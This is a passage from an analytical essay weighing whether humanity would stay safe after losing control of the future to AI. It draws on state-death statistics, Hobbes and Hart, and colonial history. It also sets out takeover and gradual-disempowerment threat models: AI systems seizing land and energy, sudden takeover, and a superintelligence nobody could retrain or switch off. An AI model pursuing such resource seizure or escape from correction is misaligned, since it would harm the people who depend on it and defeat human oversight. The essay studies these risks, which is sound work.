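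### People whose work nobody needs now

Many people are already safe even though nobody needs their work. Rich countries spend a large part of their budgets on pensioners and also support people whose disabilities are so severe that they will never have a job. If the powerful protected only those whose work they needed, these people would be in great danger.

Defenders of the labour reply can explain some of this. Children will work later, so a ruler who wants workers in twenty years has to keep them alive. Workers in their forties want the state to keep its promises to pensioners because they expect to rely on the same promises, so a government that stopped paying pensions would upset its workers as well as its pensioners.

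None of this explains why countries support people who have never worked and never will. Their parents love them, and many strangers think it would be monstrous to abandon them. So the labour reply is false if it means each person's safety depends on her own usefulness.

But the parents and the strangers vote, pay taxes and serve in the army. If a government tried to abandon disabled children, it would face millions of angry people whose cooperation it needed. Once it needed nobody's cooperation, the same anger could have much less effect. The example of pensioners and disabled people shows that workers will protect others who cannot work, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if nobody could.

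Pensions and disability payments do count against the view that need is the only protection. Some of the people who set them are rich and secure, and support them because they think it right. If people like that controlled the AI systems, they might support everyone else for the same reason. Duvenaud puts much less weight on this motive. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told 80,000 Hours, adding that a human dictator who did not need his citizens would frighten him more than a machine government that did.

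### If people own the AI systems

Another objection is that people will own the AI systems and so will receive the profits. Barnett expects that many would then live on income from capital. If automation made the economy ten times as large and all the income still went to people, their average income would be ten times as high.

An average can obscure large differences, since anyone without shares would get nothing. Duvenaud also doubts that ordinary people will be able to invest in the most profitable companies. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours in August 2025, the general public could not buy shares in Anthropic or xAI.

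Duvenaud is gloomier than Barnett about how the English aristocracy fared during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats had land and political connections, and they could see the new industries growing, but they mostly failed to share in the new wealth. He tentatively thinks they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. But they still lived in a country that needed human workers.

Owning land may not be enough to keep it. Duvenaud notes that people already defend property taxes by arguing that they push elderly couples out of houses too big for them and make room for families. Suppose a family pays a yearly tax of 1% on land worth €100,000, and the land then becomes useful to machines in a way that raises its value to €10 million. The tax bill goes from €1,000 to €100,000 a year. The family may have to sell, although nobody has broken the law. They would get a high price, but if all the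 other land were in demand for machine use as well, the family might not find anywhere to move to.

Duvenaud's interviewer suggested that humans and AI systems would have agreed long before then to set aside part of the Earth for humans. Duvenaud asked who would sign such an agreement. He compared humans to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single government that liked monkeys could protect the forest, but if nobody is in charge, each newcomer at its edge has a reason to clear a little more. He therefore thinks a good outcome requires strong global coordination, which could also go badly wrong.

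He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not go on collecting a small income forever. But according to Rob Wiblin's summary of the interview, he puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%. That figure covers more than gradual disempowerment, because he thinks the most likely course is that humans lose some influence gradually and then lose the rest in a sudden takeover.

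### If governments share the wealth

Governments could tax AI companies and give the money to everyone. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects AI to increase inequality and social tension, but he thinks economic growth and the capacity of democratic governments to respond may soften the effects. Growth would make the payments easier to afford. If output per person rose tenfold, a government could give everyone today's average income using a tenth of total output.

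Kulveit and colleagues reply that paying citizens an income from AI taxes would solve an economic problem but create a political one. Today the government depends on citizens for money. Under this scheme citizens would depend on the government, which could threaten to cut off anyone who caused trouble. They would have to rely on the state to behave well when it had lost its reasons to do so.

Drago and Laine add that a generous country could fall behind its rivals. How far behind depends on what the payments replace. Suppose one country invests half its output and grows by 10% a year. Another gives a tenth of its output to its citizens, which reduces its investment to 40% and its growth to 8%. After 50 years, the first country's economy will be 2.5 times as large as the second's. That is a serious disadvantage in a war, but many countries today live safely beside neighbours with much larger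 economies. If the payments instead came from money that the rich would have spent on luxuries, the country would lose no growth.

Duvenaud worries that the payments would set groups against each other in politics. When people earn their own living, one person's success usually does not hurt another. If everyone lived on a share of a fixed fund, each group could gain only at the expense of the others. He admits that people could also campaign together for a larger fund.

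Duvenaud expects the unemployed to spend much of their free time on such campaigns, and governments to take away their freedoms in response. His interviewer saw a tension, since these citizens would be too weak to keep their rights but strong enough to frighten the state. Duvenaud replied that the state would act because their protests were so effective. His account is coherent only if the state acts when it no longer needs its citizens but they can still cause it trouble. A government that acted too early would face strikes and disobedient soldiers.

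### Whether people would let it happen

Commentators disagree about how bad gradual disempowerment would be. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls it the default result of building superintelligence, even if AI systems obey their users, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the disasters it could lead to depend on AI systems being misaligned, and that they are much less worrying than AI systems that seek power.

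Loyal AI systems would probably help, because they could warn people that they were losing influence and advise them how to keep it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that it will be enough. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as Europeans did before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let citizens use AI systems that are good at organising protests.

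In August 2026, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, published a more basic criticism. He argues that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, each loss of influence makes the next one more likely. Jedlička objects that the losses would also provoke reactions that slow or reverse the process, and he names several causal steps that he thinks are missing:

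- **Interpretation.** People respond to what they believe is happening. If depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. A widespread belief that AI will take everyone's job could likewise have large effects before AI takes many jobs.
- **Organised conflict.** Groups form to fight over new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", who make their living from AI, opposing movements of people whom it has left without work.
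- **Lock-in.** Early decisions are hard to reverse. Britain settled the width of its railway tracks by law in 1846, and early rules about AI might last as long.
- **Differences between countries.** The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world.
- **Attachment and resentment.** Some people will grow fond of AI companions and defend them, while others will resist systems that seem to limit their freedom.

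The "social singularity" in his title is a sudden change in society, caused by people expecting extremely powerful AI, that is large enough to redirect how they develop or use it. It could happen before such AI exists and could stop anyone from building it. Predicting disempowerment might therefore help prevent it.

His criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why competition would defeat it. They propose rules and taxes to limit AI's influence, then predict that companies will evade these measures and that countries which adopt them will fall behind. They say little about what happens if millions of angry people make automation politically impossible in several large countries at once.

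Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely that is. He concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it opposed, and that a gradual decline could go on for a long time before anyone rebelled. He also allows that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee unrest and steer it.

Most of the resistance he describes also works because other people need the resisters. The Hollywood strike hurt the studios because they could not make their programmes without writers. So his criticism gives some reason to hope that people will stop the process while they still have this power, but little reason to think they would be safe after losing it.

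### Which work would go first

Companies and governments would probably stop needing people for some kinds of work before others. Drago and Laine expect automation to begin in the offices of large companies, because robots are further behind than AI that works on a computer. These companies would first hire fewer juniors, which is easier than dismissing staff. Later they would use a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse for layoffs, and then replace managers with AI, starting at the lowest level. In a few companies, the board might replace the chief executive with AI too.

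Drago and Laine list several things that could slow this down, such as regulation, trade unions and sceptical managers. Senior staff whose work depends on prestige or personal contact might also keep their jobs longer than programmers.

If office work is automated first, office wages and the taxes on them would shrink while governments still needed people as soldiers and police. The unemployed would keep some protection for a while, but would have to use it before robots could replace the army.

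## Whether the safety of individuals shows the safety of humanity

An unemployed person may be safe because soldiers would refuse to fire on her, and a pensioner may be safe because her children vote. Both rely on other people for protection, but humanity as a whole has no other people to rely on, so it might be in danger even if nearly every person and small nation has been safe.

### What a safe schoolteacher refutes

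The safety of a schoolteacher, like that of the pedestrian on the crossing, refutes only the general rule that people without power are in danger. The loss-of-control argument does not depend on that rule, since AI Impacts' blog version concludes only that the future will "probably" be bad. But to justify "probably", its defenders must show that the risk is more than one half, not just that powerlessness makes harm more likely. If losing control raised humanity's risk of ruin from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, humanity would still probably be fine.

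The example of the schoolteacher can be evidence against a claim about probability when it is part of a statistic. Most powerless people are safe, and humanity without control would be powerless, so perhaps humanity would be safe too. This argument is reasonable if humanity would share whatever keeps those people safe. Similarly, an insurer who knows that houses in a town seldom flood can cheaply insure another house there, but not one at the edge of the river.

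The schoolteacher's safety fits more than one explanation. Perhaps the strong seldom want to harm the weak, or perhaps they often would if other people did not stop them. Either way, we would expect her to be safe in Lyon, where other people do stop them, so a million more safe schoolteachers would not help us choose between the explanations. Cases in which nobody could step in are much more informative, even if there are few.

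### From each person to everyone

Any customer of a bank can withdraw all her money, but only because the other customers don't do the same. The bank has lent most of the money out, so it couldn't pay everyone at once. The safety of the weak may be similar, since each weak person is safe partly because other people are strong.

Police and courts protect the schoolteacher, and allies protect Luxembourg. Even people who do nothing to help may be counting on others to do it. Zagorac observes that we often excuse ourselves from helping a distant person by supposing that someone closer will. She also notes that the need for protection grows as the number of possible protectors falls. If all humans were weak, no human protectors would be left.

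Individuals also have a little power of their own. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that people are so nearly equal that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest". A weak man can plot in secret or join forces with others in the same danger. Even a tyrant is vulnerable when he sleeps or eats food that someone else has cooked.

Both methods would work less well against AI. One assassination is enough to remove a king, but an AI system with copies in a hundred data centres would survive the loss of any one copy. Humans could join forces, but once all of humanity had done so, there would be no more humans to recruit.

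Hobbes adds that no fixed number of allies is enough. The number needed depends on "comparison with the enemy we fear", and a group is large enough to be safe when its enemy can't be confident of winning. Eight billion people might deter a moderately capable AI system but not a superintelligence. They would also have to act together, because a crowd in which everyone follows their own judgement can be "subdued by a very few that agree together".

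In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart uses this rough equality to help explain why societies have laws. No individual is strong enough to dominate the rest for long without help, so even strong people have reason to accept rules against violence. Hart stresses that these facts could change. Some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own species, and if people became similarly immune to one another, they would lose an obvious reason for a law against killing.

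AI systems could be in that position towards humans, able to hurt them but hard to hurt in return. They might still be vulnerable to one another and so want laws among themselves. As with Hanson's single law, those laws would benefit humans only if they also covered humans.

In Part II of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people set up governments by agreement because nobody could rule all the others by force. A man with "Power Irresistible" could have done so, and would have had no reason not to rule as he saw fit. Hobbes imagines such a man defending his subjects and does not say he would have been cruel, but they could not have stopped him if he had been. Hobbes's own example of irresistible power is God, who made Job suffer although Job had done nothing to deserve it.

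Human tyrants have never had power of this kind. Lagerspetz (2011), in *Hart's The Concept of Law as a Study in Social Philosophy*, discusses Hume's argument that force is always on the side of the governed because there are so many of them. Even a Roman emperor who could drive his subjects like animals had to persuade his guards.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka replied that a ruler might not need even the guards' goodwill. Suppose a ruler has three subjects, and each obeys only because he expects the other two to punish him if he doesn't. All three hate the ruler and could easily overthrow him together, but he stays in power because they fear one another.

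Kavka's example shows that a group can be strong even when each of its members is helpless. Other people therefore do not always protect the weak, since they may be the ones carrying out the tyrant's orders. Still, his three subjects would be free as soon as each learned what the other two really thought. If humanity were weaker than the AI systems in control, people could lose even if they trusted each other completely.

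### Whether AI systems would protect humans from one another

Barnett compares one person with the rest of humanity, which partly avoids the problem of using each individual's safety to infer humanity's safety. There are no outsiders to protect that person from everyone else, so she is safe only because the others are not united against her.

Humans could be safe among AI systems in the same way if the AI systems were divided and some sided with humans. Bales thinks this is possible. If no single system were dominant, humans could form alliances with some AI systems against others. They could also use the AI systems they still controlled, which might reduce an attacker's advantage even if those systems were less advanced. An AI system that tried to seize power by force would then run a serious risk.

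Having more AI systems might not make humanity safer in every way. Bales cites research which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely. But the research also found that trade with many partners can make war between the two more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner. An AI system that could trade with many other AI systems would lose less by attacking humans.

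Divisions among the powerful are also not enough to keep the weak safe. When Bob attacks the schoolteacher, other people step in because they care about her, because they want the law to hold, or because they would lose by letting Bob get away with it. AI systems would need a reason like these to protect humans. Two companies competing to build on a meadow do nothing for the field mice in it. Barnett's comparison makes it easier to see how humanity could be safe, but we still have to ask what the AI systems would want.

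### Two hundred states and one protector

Suppose, using invented figures, that each of 200 states has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a century. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them are destroyed is 0.01²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is practically zero. But if they all depend on one protector that has a 1% chance of failing, and all would be destroyed if it failed, that chance is 1%.

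| | Independent risks | One shared protector |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular state perishes | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of states that perish | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that none perishes | 13% | 99% |
| Chance that all perish | 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 1% |

A century in which no state perishes is about seven times as likely when the states share a protector as when their risks are independent. A historian might find such a record reassuring, but states that share a protector usually look safer even though they could all perish together.

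The historian would also learn much less from their survival. If the risks are independent, she has 200 separate trials and can be fairly sure that each state's risk is below about 1.5%, because with a higher risk all 200 would survive the century less than one time in twenty. If the states share a protector, she has only one trial, and even a protector with a 90% chance of failing would get through one century in ten.

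Real risks are probably a mixture of separate and shared ones. Suppose that each state has a separate risk of perishing of about 1%, and that there is also a one in ten thousand risk of all of them perishing together. The shared risk would make almost no difference to how often individual states perished, so historians would hardly notice it, but it would account for nearly all of the danger to humanity.

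The comparison does give the objection some support. Everyone can't perish unless each person does, so the risk to all is never higher than the risk to any one of them. If we knew that each state had only a 1% risk of being destroyed over the next century, including any risk from AI, the risk that all states are destroyed could be no more than 1%. But a good record is mainly evidence about dangers that strike often enough to leave victims, and it can easily leave out a danger that would strike everyone at once and has not done so yet.

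With AI, the protection that all states share might be that humans run the world. Every government now consists of people and needs many others to work for it. If that ended everywhere at about the same time, the safety of 200 states would amount to one piece of evidence rather than 200. Jedlička expects countries to follow different paths, which suggests that it might end in some countries decades before others. Their risks would then be more separate, and the survivors could learn from what happened elsewhere.

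This argument weakens one reason for thinking humanity is safe, but it gives no reason to think the shared risk is large. The record of individual states would look much the same whether the protector's chance of failing were one in a million or nine in ten.

### Why nobody has seen humanity die out

When an army destroys a city, people elsewhere survive to record it, but nobody would be left to record human extinction. Historians can therefore count lost cities and states, but could not find a past human extinction even if the risk had been great.

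If the risk of extinction were 1% a century on 1,000 inhabited planets and 50% a century on another 1,000, about 904 of the safer planets would still be inhabited after ten centuries, but only about one of the dangerous ones. On every surviving planet, the species would have a history without extinction, whatever the risk had been.

Philosophers disagree about what these historians should conclude. One view is that each should think her planet is probably one of the safer ones, since nearly all the surviving planets are. Another is that she was certain to find a record of survival if she found any record at all, so she can't infer anything from it about how safe her planet was. On the first view, humanity's long survival is good evidence that past risks were low. But humanity faced those risks in a world without powerful AI, so even then its survival would be little evidence about the risk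 of losing control to AI.

### What individuals lack

The objection also depends on what lacking control means. Grace points out that the concept is vague and that control is not zero-sum, so one party can gain it without another losing the same amount.

Bales distinguishes two kinds of power that people often confuse. *Power over* someone is the ability to get her to do things she would not otherwise do. *Power to* is the ability to do a wide range of things, such as build a house or treat a disease. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich, which increases her power to do things, but her patients benefit too. By contrast, illegitimate power over people always leaves them worse off. Legitimate power over people need not, as in Bales's example of an honourable basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit.

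He uses the distinction to criticise the simple argument that AI systems will gain power, that one party's gain in power is always another's loss, and that humans will therefore lose power. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because things like money and energy are useful for almost any goal. But that is a reason to expect them to seek power to do things, which needn't take anything from anyone else. So the argument works only by changing the meaning of "power" partway through.

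The schoolteacher has little power over anyone outside her classroom, but much power to live as she likes. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American of this century. Fetching water could take Alice all day, whereas Bob can order drinks from another continent. Bob owes nearly all of this ability to what others have discovered and built. According to Field in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, Hobbes came to hold a similar view of power. He first treated an individual's power as her natural abilities, and later as something that depends on society.

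The people in the objection have little say over the future, but other people supply most of what they need for a good life. Their safety shows only that someone can be safe without much say while others provide for them. If AI systems ran the farms and power stations, humans might have even more than Bob does, but only as long as the AI systems kept providing it.

AI systems might stop providing it without ever wanting to rule people. Bales argues that they would want power over humans mainly to use human labour or to prevent human interference. This makes sense only in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone", where AI systems are strong enough to rule people but weak enough to need or fear them. More capable systems might not bother to rule, but they would also have less reason to avoid doing harm. They could take what people need without giving anyone an order, just as a company can drain a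 lake for its factory without ever speaking to the people who fish there.

How much AI systems took would depend on their goals. Bales contrasts a system that has to advise on a single share trade within the next minute with one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The second might find a use for nearly everything, including the world's farmland, which the first would not need. He considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such unlimited goals.

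He also describes a future in which humanity has lost control but is safe. AI systems run the rest of the galaxy while humans keep the Earth, perhaps because the humans have weapons they could still fire after an attack. This is a better counterexample than the schoolteacher because it concerns humanity as a whole. But it is imaginary, so it can show only that losing control need not be disastrous, not how likely a disaster would be. The humans in it can also still defend themselves, so they have some power even though they don't control the future.

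### The argument repaired

Defenders of the loss-of-control argument can answer the objection by stating the premises that they had left out:

1. AI systems will come to make most of the important decisions, so humans will lose control of the future.
2. Humans will then be unable to stop AI systems from harming them, and nobody else will do it for them.
3. The AI systems in control will not care about people, or not enough to give up much for them.
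4. They will not need people's work, taxes or cooperation.
5. They will want the land, energy or materials that people use to live.
6. So they will probably take these things, and the future will be bad for humans.

If AI systems cared enough about people, they would leave people what they needed. If AI systems needed people, they would have a reason to keep enough of them alive. If humans could still retaliate, or if other AI systems enforced humans' property rights, an AI system might lose more than it gained by taking what people needed.

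It also matters that AI systems would want what people use. Grace remarks that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them or obviously have more control over the environment. As far as we know, elephants neither care about gnats nor need them, but this does not endanger the gnats, because elephants have little use for anything gnats live on.

The schoolteacher is not a counterexample to the repaired argument, because the people who could harm her mostly care whether people like her live, and need the work that some of them do. They would also gain little by taking her flat, and other people would try to stop them.

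After the repair, there is much more to establish. Suppose someone gives each of the first five premises a 90% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then about 59%, which is enough for "probably". At 80% each, it falls to about 33%.

These figures do not cover the whole risk, because humans could also fare badly if one of the premises were false. AI systems that needed people might enslave them, and systems with no use for the resources people need might still poison the air by accident. The premises also support one another to some extent. An AI system that could make all of humanity powerless could probably also do most human work, so premise 4 is more likely if premise 2 is true.

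Bales thinks the case for human disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become radically more capable than humans and pursue unlimited goals by seeking as much power as they can. In 2024, he found the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. AI has become much more capable since then, which makes premises 1 and 4 easier to believe. This progress does much less to settle premises 3 and 5, which depend on what AI systems will care about and how much they will want.

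## How weak peoples and small states have fared

The objection depends on the claim that most people and nations without power are in little danger. That is true of most people alive today. It was less true in the twentieth century, when governments killed tens of millions of civilians. It was false for most small states in nineteenth-century Africa and Asia, and for several peoples who lived on land that settlers wanted.

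### Murder and mass killing

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 homicides in 2021, or 5.8 for every 100,000 people. At that rate, about one person in 250 would be murdered over 70 years. The rate was about 0.2 per 100,000 in Japan and 50 in Jamaica, although Japanese people and Jamaicans have about equally little say over the world's future. Local gangs and police evidently affect a person's safety much more than control of the future does, which is consistent with the objection.

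The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that counts deaths in organised violence, keeps a separate tally of deaths from *one-sided violence*, in which a government or armed group deliberately kills unarmed civilians. It recorded about 14,000 such deaths in 2024, or one for every 580,000 people worldwide. The tally leaves out civilians who die in battles and bombing, so it understates how many defenceless people armies kill.

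A single year is also a poor guide, because these killings come in bursts. In 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians in Rwanda murdered at least 500,000 people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. At the worldwide rate for 2024, such killings would take 35 years to reach that number.

Estimates for the whole twentieth century vary widely. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino puts the number of civilians who died in mass killings at 60 to 150 million. Rudolph Rummel first estimated that governments killed 169 million people from 1900 to 1987, and later put the figure for the whole century at 262 million. Part of the increase came from the famine during China's Great Leap Forward. Rummel at first left out the people who starved, then added about 38 million of them after he decided that Mao had knowingly let them die.

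The world's population averaged about three billion over the century, so Valentino's range comes to 20 to 50 deaths a year per 100,000 people, roughly three to eight times the homicide rate of 2021. Over a 70-year life, that adds up to a risk of 1.4% to 3.4%, so even in that century the great majority of people did not die this way.

Some groups faced much greater danger. Nazi Germany and its allies murdered about six million of Europe's roughly nine million Jews. A Jewish schoolteacher in Warsaw in 1938 could not have judged her own danger from the average person's risk. Rummel also found that governments with few checks on their power did nearly all the killing, and that democracies hardly ever killed their own citizens in large numbers. So the record supports the claim that most powerless people are safe, but counts against the stronger claim that powerlessness is no evidence of danger.

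### How often states have died

Luxembourg is safe today, but Germany invaded it in 1914 and again in 1940, and annexed it in 1942. *State Death in the International System*, by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2004), was the first systematic study of how often states die. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. That can happen without bloodshed, as when Bavaria gave up its independence to join the German Empire in 1871.

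Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, as Fazal (2022) reports in *The Return of Conquest?*. The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now, so each had about a 0.5% chance of dying each year. At that rate, four in ten would disappear within a century. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently, usually when an enemy army took the capital and annexed the country.

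After 1945, violent state death almost stopped. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on Fazal's article, reports 50 deaths among 202 states since 1816, 35 of them violent. It puts the yearly risk of violent death after 1945 at about 6% of the earlier level. If seven in ten of the earlier deaths were violent, a typical state's risk of a violent death within a century fell from about 30% to about 2%.

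Fazal also found that a state's power had little to do with whether it survived. This is probably the best evidence for the strong version of the objection, that weakness is not even a sign of danger. But she measures power as a state's share of the world's military and economic resources, which does not show how the state compares with the neighbour most likely to attack it. Her data also cover only states with at least half a million people and some diplomatic recognition, so they leave out peoples too weak to form such a state.

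Location mattered much more. A *buffer state*, which lies between two rivals, was about 2.4 times as likely to die violently as other states. Each rival might prefer the buffer to stay independent, but neither can trust the other to leave it alone, so each has a reason to seize it first. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided up Poland between 1772 and 1795 for this kind of reason, and Polish reforms and alliances did not save it. Alliances made no clear difference in Fazal's statistics either.

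The fate of the buffer states is a reason to doubt that competition between AI systems would keep humans safe. Bales suggested that humans could ally with some AI systems against others. But two rival systems that both wanted the Earth's energy might each seize it to keep it from the other, even if both would have been content to leave it with humans.

### The states that the standard list leaves out

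Fazal took her list of states from the Correlates of War project, a standard source for research on war. To qualify, a state needed diplomats from both Britain and France. For 1820 the list contains 23 states, all in Europe and the Americas. In *Before Colonization*, Butcher (2025) and his coauthor Ryan Griffiths also count the states this rule leaves out, and find that the world had more states in 1825 than it has today. A review in the *Asian Review of Books* gives their figure for 1820 as about 219.

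The two lists converge around the First World War, when colonisation was at its height. By then European empires had absorbed most of the states that the standard list leaves out. Butcher calls this "mass state death". Some, including Fiji, Korea and Cambodia, later became independent again, but many did not.

The missing states also make the statistics understate the risk of conquest. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, a slight that Fazal says often preceded invasion. A list of states that had British and French diplomats therefore leaves out many of the states that Britain and France were about to conquer.

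Trade did not protect these states well. African and Asian countries that had commercial treaties with Britain or France were more likely to cease to exist as independent states than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted British or French embassies and consulates. Salib and Goldstein hope that many small trades will keep the peace between humans and AI systems, but in the nineteenth century, trading partners were safer if the stronger side also recognised them as fellow members of the community of states.

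### What has protected small states since 1945

Many researchers attribute the survival of small states to a rule that states should not change borders by force. Zacher (2001) traces its growing acceptance in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*. Governments had moral reasons to support the rule, but practical ones mattered more. Zacher explains that industrialised countries mainly feared that a fight over territory could start another major war. Fazal adds that nuclear weapons made such a war more frightening, and that growing trade let countries buy what they would once have had to conquer.

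Like Hanson's single law, a similar rule among AI systems would help humans only if it covered humans too. Nineteenth-century European governments were quite careful to respect one another's borders while they divided up Africa.

*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) casts doubt on how much the rule against conquest achieved, even among states. Using new data, Altman found that attempts to take part of a country remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Attackers used to start a war and then occupy large areas. Now they more often seize a small area with few people and no garrison, and gamble that the victim won't fight for it. Altman concludes that governments care more about avoiding war than about respecting borders. If he is right, small states are safe mainly because trying to conquer them could start a war. An AI system that could take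 land at almost no risk would not have that reason to hold back.

In *How States Die*, Douglas Lemke studies every group that controls territory, including unrecognised ones such as Somaliland, and finds that strength is unrelated to survival. One chapter, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), reports that recognised states in the developing world did not become less likely to die after 1945. Only unrecognised groups became less likely to die, which is odd if the cause was a rule about how recognised states should treat each other. However, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch points out in a review that Lemke counts as state deaths some cases in which rebels replace a government. Many people would call those civil wars, so Lemke and Fazal are partly counting different things.

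Conquerors also have to consider the occupation that follows, which is expensive when the population resists. Fazal says few occupations have achieved their long-term political aims. About half of the states that lost their independence by force since 1816 later regained it, often because their people refused to accept the conquest. Luxembourg, however, regained its independence because American troops drove the Germans out.

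Neither kind of recovery would be likely under dominant AI. Resistance hurts a ruler who wants to govern people and tax them much more than one who wants only their land. Robot soldiers would not get tired or homesick. Humanity would have no outside army, like the American one, to liberate it, and a destroyed state can be restored only if its people are still alive.

A state can also keep its territory but lose control of its government. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government and claimed no land. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978, though it claimed some disputed islands. *Puppet Sovereigns and Occupation by Proxy* (Vishchyk and Pizzi, 2026) examines whether a foreign power can legally count as an occupier when it controls a country through a local government that was once legitimate. Safe borders can even make life worse for the people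 inside them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to keep his neighbours out.

### Ukraine and Greenland

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the first attempt in over 30 years to conquer an entire recognised country. Russia controlled around 7% of Ukraine before the invasion. By 20 November 2025 it fully or partly controlled 19.3%, according to an AFP analysis in Arab News' *US plan sees Ukraine ceding territory same size as Luxembourg*. The difference is about 74,000 square kilometres. Meduza's *Behind the contact line* (2026) cites a Ukrainian estimate that as many as six million of the country's citizens, including about 1.5 million children, live under occupation.

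But Ukraine has survived almost five years of war with a much stronger neighbour. In December 2026, Cecire judged Russia's demands structurally unachievable in *Russia is Still Fighting its War Against Ukraine*. Ukraine's resistance and foreign weapons made conquest much harder. This is encouraging for small states with powerful allies, but humanity would have to find such allies among the AI systems.

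Denmark faced a threat from its most powerful ally. Hathaway and Shapiro's *Might Unmakes Right* (2025) warned that President Trump's threats to take territory by force were undermining a ban on conquest that dates to a 1928 treaty. At Davos in January 2026, Trump ruled out using force to acquire Greenland, according to the International Bar Association's *Greenland crisis to have significant implications for international order*. Denmark reached a deal with him in September. Chatham House's *Denmark’s Greenland deal with Trump is a victory for diplomacy over bullying* (2026) credits Danish diplomats with rallying support abroad, keeping the dispute out of the limelight and addressing what the United States actually needed.

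That strategy works when the stronger side's real needs are compatible with the weaker side's survival. A country that wants military bases in Greenland can have them without removing the Greenlanders. The Greenlanders might find it harder to accommodate an AI system that aimed to cover the island with data centres.

The ban on conquest has always depended heavily on the United States. Fazal, in *State Death*, warned that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. So small states have been safe since 1945 partly because many of them shared one protector, which makes their long survival weaker evidence than it looks.

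### A plan for middle powers

In 2026 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published a plan for countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. It assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence, and that the United States might then produce about 99% of the world's output. It says that these middle powers will, by default, be "left in the dust", and does not assume that they will stay safe just because they are safe now.

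The plan relies on the United States needing allies to stay ahead of China. Middle powers could supply chips, chipmaking equipment and military support in exchange for guaranteed access to the best AI. They could host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and keep their nuclear weapons. They would also need a credible threat to supply China instead. Once the danger was widely understood, they could even demand the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

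Access to AI might be enough to keep these countries rich. Factories, skilled workers and trusted brands make AI more useful, and most of them are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, much of the profit could go to whoever has those factories, workers and brands.

In Fazal's data, being located between two rivals was dangerous for a state, whereas Forethought treats rivalry as an opportunity. The explanation is probably that rivalry helps a weak country when it has something that is worth more if handed over willingly. Poland's neighbours wanted its land, which they could take by force. But an invader who seized a chip factory might find that the engineers had fled and the machines no longer worked.

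The plan's second stage, if the United States pulls too far ahead anyway, is to get it to build a superintelligence that refuses to crush other countries. America could still become as rich as it liked, and citizens of the middle powers would lose power in relative but not absolute terms.

Forethought also gives the case against this idea. To bind itself, the United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one, which would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI. Other countries would find this very hard to verify. They would have to inspect the AI and judge whether all humans and other AI systems together could ever overpower it, which Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war. In practice, Forethought expects a gradual handover with no clear point of no return. It advises middle powers to start bargaining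 now, because their leverage will shrink as the gap grows.

The advice about timing also applies to humanity, because humans can shape AI systems now and may be unable to bargain with them later. But the second stage protects middle powers only if the superintelligence has the right values and keeps them. Otherwise, the middle powers and the United States would be in the same danger.

### Peoples whose land newcomers wanted

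The objection is weakest in cases where a far stronger group arrived and wanted the land more than it wanted the people. The figures below are common estimates, and those for the years before settlement or war are especially uncertain.

| People | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians, 1803–1835 | 3,000–8,000 | about 200 | 93–97% |
| Native Californians, 1846–1873 | about 150,000 | about 30,000 | 80% |
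| Herero, 1904–1911 | about 80,000 | about 15,000 | 81% |
| Nama, 1904–1911 | about 20,000 | about 10,000 | 50% |

In Tasmania, British settlers wanted the grasslands for sheep. Several hundred Aboriginal people and more than 200 colonists died in the fighting that followed, mostly between 1824 and 1831. The colonial government then moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died of disease. Aboriginal Tasmanians came close to dying out, but their descendants live in Tasmania today.

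In California, the gold rush brought in hundreds of thousands of newcomers after 1848. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that vigilantes, militias and soldiers killed at least 9,500 Native Californians and perhaps 16,000 or more. Disease, hunger and the loss of their homes caused much of the rest of the decline in their population. California spent over a million dollars on militia campaigns, and the federal government later repaid much of it.

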